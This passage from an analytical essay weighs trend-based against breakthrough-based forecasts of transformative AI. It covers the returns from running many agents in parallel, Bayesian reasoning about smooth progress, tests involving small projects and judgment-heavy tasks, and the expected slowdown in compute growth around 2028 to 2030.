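A company that wants more AI researchers can run more copies of the same model. OpenAI's best-known example is its announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Naam, around 10,000 agents worked on it at once for 88 hours, or about a hundred years of work for one agent running nonstop. He understands the excitement but points out that the number of agents doesn't measure how much each additional one contributed.

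Naam argues that parallel agents can solve many separate problems sooner but help much less with a single hard problem, where the gains from enlarging the team shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. The clearest evidence he finds on larger teams suggests that each tenfold increase in agents adds at best a fixed amount of ability, and possibly less each time. Returns that weak can't sustain the feedback loop if each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last.

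Suppose, for example, that 40% of problems are within an agent's reach, that it has a 20% chance of solving each of those, and that attempts are independent. One agent solves 8% of the problems, ten agents solve 36%, and a hundred solve 40%. A million agents also solve 40%, because they are copies of the same model and none of them can solve the rest.

His figures from inside OpenAI are even less favourable. Token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. That implies an exponent of about 0.1, compared with 0.55 for labour in Greenblatt's formula. Naam tentatively estimates that the software loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

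The OpenAI comparison is probably too harsh. Tokens are a poor measure of research labour, since a model can use them to think harder about one experiment and may learn more from it. The number of experiments also depends on how much compute the company allocates to them, so a shortage of chips would produce the same result however good the agents were. Naam acknowledges he has less experimental data than he would like and that the returns may change.

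His argument is also about adding copies of today's models, but models keep improving, and a better model can put more problems within reach. Noahpinion, the blog that republished his article, similarly doubts that the limits on swarms matter much while the underlying models improve so steadily. METR's result may reflect this improvement in models, since Anthropic's researchers have been getting better assistants as well as more of them.

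### New concepts or faster work on known ones

Naam expects self-improvement to need conceptual breakthroughs to sustain itself, and doubts that parallel agents will supply them. This puts him near the breakthrough account, though he does not object to measuring trends. On his view, AI would speed up existing lines of research until they reached diminishing returns, and the date of the next paradigm would remain about as uncertain as it is now.

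Self-improvement and a new paradigm are separate possibilities. AI could speed up research on LLMs for years through better data, code and training methods without a new paradigm replacing LLMs. People could also discover a different paradigm with little help from AI. Someone who thinks LLMs lack something essential can therefore accept every number in METR's study and still not expect transformative AI soon. METR measured how fast models improve on an index, and a missing ability might hardly affect that index.

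AI research helps the trend account only if AI has some chance of finding the missing idea. Suppose each serious attempt has a one in a million chance. Ten thousand attempts would find the idea about 1% of the time, and a million would find it 63% of the time, so more compute would bring the discovery sooner. If the model can't form the idea at all, as Benson-Tilsen suspects, a million attempts would find nothing. Neither Naam's experiments nor METR's study measures this chance, and a one in a million chance is hard to distinguish from zero using a record of failed attempts.

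Most of what METR heard at Anthropic was about AI assisting with research. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described significant "signs of life" that this could happen soon. METR's own estimate covers work that a program or a language model can grade, and models still showed weak judgement in its trials of open-ended tasks. Deciding which strange idea deserves a year of effort is more like those open-ended tasks than like the benchmarks.

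AI researchers have an advantage over those in most fields because they can often test an idea by training a small network and measuring its errors. An AI system with little judgement could make up for it by testing thousands of ideas that a person would have rejected. The Navier–Stokes result suggests that a large search can find what people had failed to find, at least where there is a proof to check. It doesn't show whether the agents needed a new concept or an enormous search among familiar techniques.

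But small tests are least reliable for the ideas that matter most here, because some methods, like the transformer, show most of their advantage only at scale. To avoid discarding the right idea, a company would have to run large tests of many unlikely ones. Companies can't copy chips the way they can copy AI researchers, and each large test would use compute that could otherwise go to improving the models they already sell.

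## Observations that would tell the two accounts apart

If a company found a missing idea in one of those large tests, both sides could cite it as support. Trend forecasters would add the gain to *A(t)*, their term for algorithmic progress, and redraw the curve through it. Supporters of the breakthrough account would say that transformative AI had depended on this discovery. The result would do little to settle the dispute unless people had stated their predictions beforehand.

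### Fitting the record afterwards

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by observing how much AI improved, working out how much of the improvement extra compute explains, and attributing the rest to algorithms. Suppose compute grows fourfold in a year, and models improve as much as the previous year's would have with twelve times the compute. The researchers record a threefold algorithmic gain. If a discovery made models improve as much as 400 times the compute would have, they would record a hundredfold gain. This method can fit any past year, because it sets the algorithmic gain to whatever value accounts for the improvement that compute doesn't explain.

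The breakthrough account is also compatible with almost any outcome. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2035, its supporters could say that nobody has had the necessary idea yet, and they could say the same in 2050 or 2100. If AGI came in 2029 from a larger version of today's reasoning models, they could say that reasoning training had been the breakthrough.

A trend forecaster has to name a quantity, a threshold, and how fast algorithms will improve for a given growth in compute, with a range narrow enough that the forecast could turn out wrong. Someone who expects a breakthrough has to name the ability that present methods lack, say how far those methods will get without it, and describe a result that would change their mind.

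In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, a reader asked Ord whether steady progress to the end of the year would show that developers had found a new S-curve. Ord expected a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought developers could still increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and tenfold again after that. He also wouldn't have been surprised if METR's time horizons kept growing because companies spent more compute on each answer.

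Growth in METR's time horizon sped up in 2026 rather than slowing, which, given those allowances, counts only a little against Ord. Growth at the current pace through 2028 would count against him much more.

Abram Demski made a vaguer commitment in his dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. He said that timelines should be longer if deep learning kept the weaknesses Benson-Tilsen had listed, but he gave no date by which those weaknesses should be gone. He also admitted that his median for superintelligence tended to be decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after he talked to Kokotajlo. The evidence the three of them share apparently leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

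### How much smooth progress should change anyone's mind

Under Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probability under the first to its probability under the second.

Suppose someone starts at even odds, and then AI improves smoothly for another year. If this had a probability of 0.8 on the trend account and 0.4 on the breakthrough account:

chance of the trend account = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%

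But many people who expect a breakthrough also expect benchmarks to rise smoothly until present methods stall. If they gave another smooth year a probability of 0.7, that year would raise the probability of the trend account only from 50% to 53%. Five such years would raise it to about 66% if the years were independent, which they aren't. A stall would be slightly more informative. With the same probabilities and starting point, it would lower the trend account to 40%.

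Some observations would move the odds much further but are unlikely. Suppose a small project has a 10% chance of overtaking the leading companies within five years if the breakthrough account is right, and a 2% chance if the trend account is right. Starting from 50%, the probability of the trend account would fall to 17% if this happened and rise to 52% if it didn't. These numbers are illustrative, and people on the two sides would need to agree on real ones in advance.

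| What to watch | Result favouring the trend account | Result favouring the breakthrough account |
|---|---|---|
| Ability when growth in training compute slows | It slows by about the amount forecasters stated beforehand | It stalls while compute is still growing fast, or leaps after compute growth has slowed |
| The curve when developers change methods | It continues, perhaps with a new slope | It stays flat for years before the new method, or jumps by several years' progress |
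| A project with about 1% of the leaders' compute | It remains years behind | It overtakes them |
| Tasks that need judgment or new concepts | They improve too, some distance behind checkable tasks | They barely improve while AI masters checkable tasks |

### Changes of method and small projects

The switch to reasoning training in 2024 is the best recent example of a change of method, and the curve continued more steeply afterward. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, by the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026), describes another useful case. In October 2025, much of the industry thought AI agents couldn't do significant jobs without continual learning, a hundredfold gain in reliability or a major change of design. Two months later, programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning or the other supposed requirements, and attributes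 the improvement to more scale and reinforcement learning.

This supports the trend account against the view that agents would be useless without those advances, but it is much weaker evidence against the view that AGI needs them.

A small project counts only if it is much smaller than the leaders, because moderate differences in compute already have little effect on how competitive a company's models are. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Anthropic, whose models were competitive, probably had a little over a million and had spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Google owned about five million, though its AI laboratory probably used less than half of them. In May 2026, the laboratory seemed to be behind both companies at agentic coding.

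A project with 1% of OpenAI's compute would have had 17,000 chips, worth about $500 million. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the improvements spread, a project that size should be about four years behind. Matching the leaders' current results in four years would be normal. Overtaking the leaders would suggest an idea that didn't come from having more compute, provided that the project hadn't benefited indirectly from the leaders' compute by training on their models' outputs.

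### Tasks without a clear answer

AI is already worse at work that needs judgment than at other work, so the useful evidence is whether that gap is growing. Wiblin thinks nobody can tell at present, because there is no common scale for the two kinds of work.

The results he collects are mixed. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-specified professional tasks, the best models beat human experts about 40% of the time in September 2025. By mid-2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, although the later graders were AI systems. On a simulated vending-machine business, profits rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year, but the test's creators think a good human player would make over $60,000. Andon Labs, which tests AI in real businesses, had models run a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Both functioned but lost money.

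On AA-Briefcase, which tests models on a month of messy office work, Claude Fable 5 completed everything in a task only about 3% of the time. Frequent small errors could explain a score that low without any missing ability. In the fifty-step example, a 3% success rate means an error rate of about 7% per step, and if errors halved every four months, success would reach about 65% a year later. A trend forecaster could predict roughly that score for mid-2027, and a score still below 10% then would be real evidence for a missing ability.

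Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from its staff. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that led its capabilities index. Repeating the test with the same tasks and standard would show whether models' judgment improves as the index rises.

Results on individual tasks might be more informative than averages. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. If later models complete the tasks in that last group, the earlier failures were probably a matter of degree. If models still never complete the same kinds of task after the horizon has grown a hundredfold, those tasks would be a good place to look for whatever the models lack.

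### When growth in compute will slow

A slowdown in compute growth would be the closest thing to a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control change one of the causes. Epoch AI expects such a slowdown within a few years.

Epoch AI finds that the length of leading AI training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It thinks runs longer than nine months aren't worthwhile, and expects companies to reach that limit around 2027. They could compensate by using more chips at once.

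The leading companies have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry's did, and yearly spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year. If that spending started from $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world output, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

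Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) adds that larger projects take longer to build. Companies can rent a small number of chips almost immediately, but a very large data centre takes two to three years and a new chip factory four to five. The paper estimates that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the lead time by about a year. Investors prefer to see returns before paying for the next step, so they have to wait longer each time. This would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

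None of this had slowed the leading companies by late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, faster than the 2.2-fold growth Epoch AI had assumed for OpenAI when it wrote about lead times. The supply of new chips is growing only about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, two companies that together started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled it each year would be using all of it in about three and a half years instead of five or six. Growth is therefore most likely to slow around 2028 to 2030, and sooner for any company whose revenue falls short of expectations.

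Ord expects a slowdown for a different reason. He thinks each increase in compute improves models less than the one before, and he told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times more compute. He thinks reinforcement learning and longer thinking have hidden this because developers could quickly multiply the compute used for them from a low base. He expects those gains to run out even if total compute keeps growing.

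If progress slows in 2027 while companies are still buying chips at the present rate, someone who expects a breakthrough could say that LLMs had reached their limit, and Ord could say that the easy gains had ended on schedule. Companies could help distinguish these explanations by publishing how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, since Ord's explanation implies that progress should slow as that amount approaches the compute used for the first stage of training.

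### What each side should expect then

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made the most explicit prediction on the trend side. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithms improve only when researchers get more compute for experiments. If the horizon and compute have both grown exponentially, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. When the model also allows for growth in the number of researchers, the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

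As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families that each kept the same training methods, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The horizon rose with compute along roughly the same line in each family, across about four orders of magnitude. It levelled off slightly at the top, which they thought might be because the larger Llama models trained on no more text than the smaller ones. They did not consider the evidence decisive.

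They then used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. Their model projected a one-month horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its old pace. At 80% reliability the delay was longer, at seven years, because more of the required growth falls in the slow period.

The 2033 date already looks too late. In OpenAI's record, the time horizon and compute had grown at nearly the same rate, so fourfold annual growth in compute should lengthen the horizon about fourfold a year. METR's latest doubling time implies that the horizon is growing tenfold a year. Either reasoning training changed how much ability a given increase in compute produces, or AI's help with research, which the model leaves out, has begun to speed up progress. The claim that growth in ability slows in proportion to growth in compute is still untested.

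Other trend forecasters expect a milder slowdown. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* argues that even if spending stopped rising relative to the economy, effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years, because chips would improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms threefold. The table compares the two views, assuming that compute now grows fourfold a year, algorithms improve threefold a year, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

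| Assumption | Horizon doubles every | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3.6 months | 100-fold |
| Compute slows to 1.4-fold a year, algorithms keep their pace | 6 months | 15-fold |
| Compute slows to 1.4-fold a year, algorithms slow in proportion | 15 months | 3-fold |

If trend forecasters choose a row only after seeing the result, almost any result will fit their account. The observations in the last two rows would also test Gundlach and colleagues' finding that algorithmic gains depend on growing compute.

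People who expect a breakthrough also disagree among themselves. Sutskever expects present methods to peter out, so the clearest evidence for his view would be a stall before compute growth slows. Once it slows, probably around 2028 to 2030, a stall could also be due to the slower growth. Byrnes thinks that companies already have more than enough compute, so slower growth should hardly affect the date of AGI.

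On the trend account, by contrast, the slowdown makes arrival either fairly soon or much later. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that repeating the scaling of the six years or so after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. Its author thinks the wait could last decades if AI hasn't reached the crucial thresholds by then. An arrival in the mid-2030s from a new kind of system, after years of slow growth in compute, would therefore favour Byrnes. Almost any arrival date would fit Ord's forecast in *Broad Timelines*, which gives transformative AI a median date of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years.

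A stall in LLM progress could also slow the growth of compute, because revenue would disappoint and investors would stop paying for larger data centres. Someone looking at the curves for ability and compute a few years later might wrongly conclude that the lack of compute had caused the stall. To tell the difference, observers would need to know which slowed first and why. A shortage of chip factories would be much better evidence that compute was the cause than a loss of confidence among investors, since it doesn't depend on how well the latest models work.

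AI's help with research, or a better method, could also hide the effect of slower compute growth. Comparing companies might help, because their growth won't all slow at the same time. If Anthropic's spending keeps growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, Whitfill and colleagues' model implies that OpenAI's horizon should grow about a fifth more slowly. METR's estimates for single models are too noisy to show a difference that small, so the comparison would work only if one company's spending growth fell much further behind.
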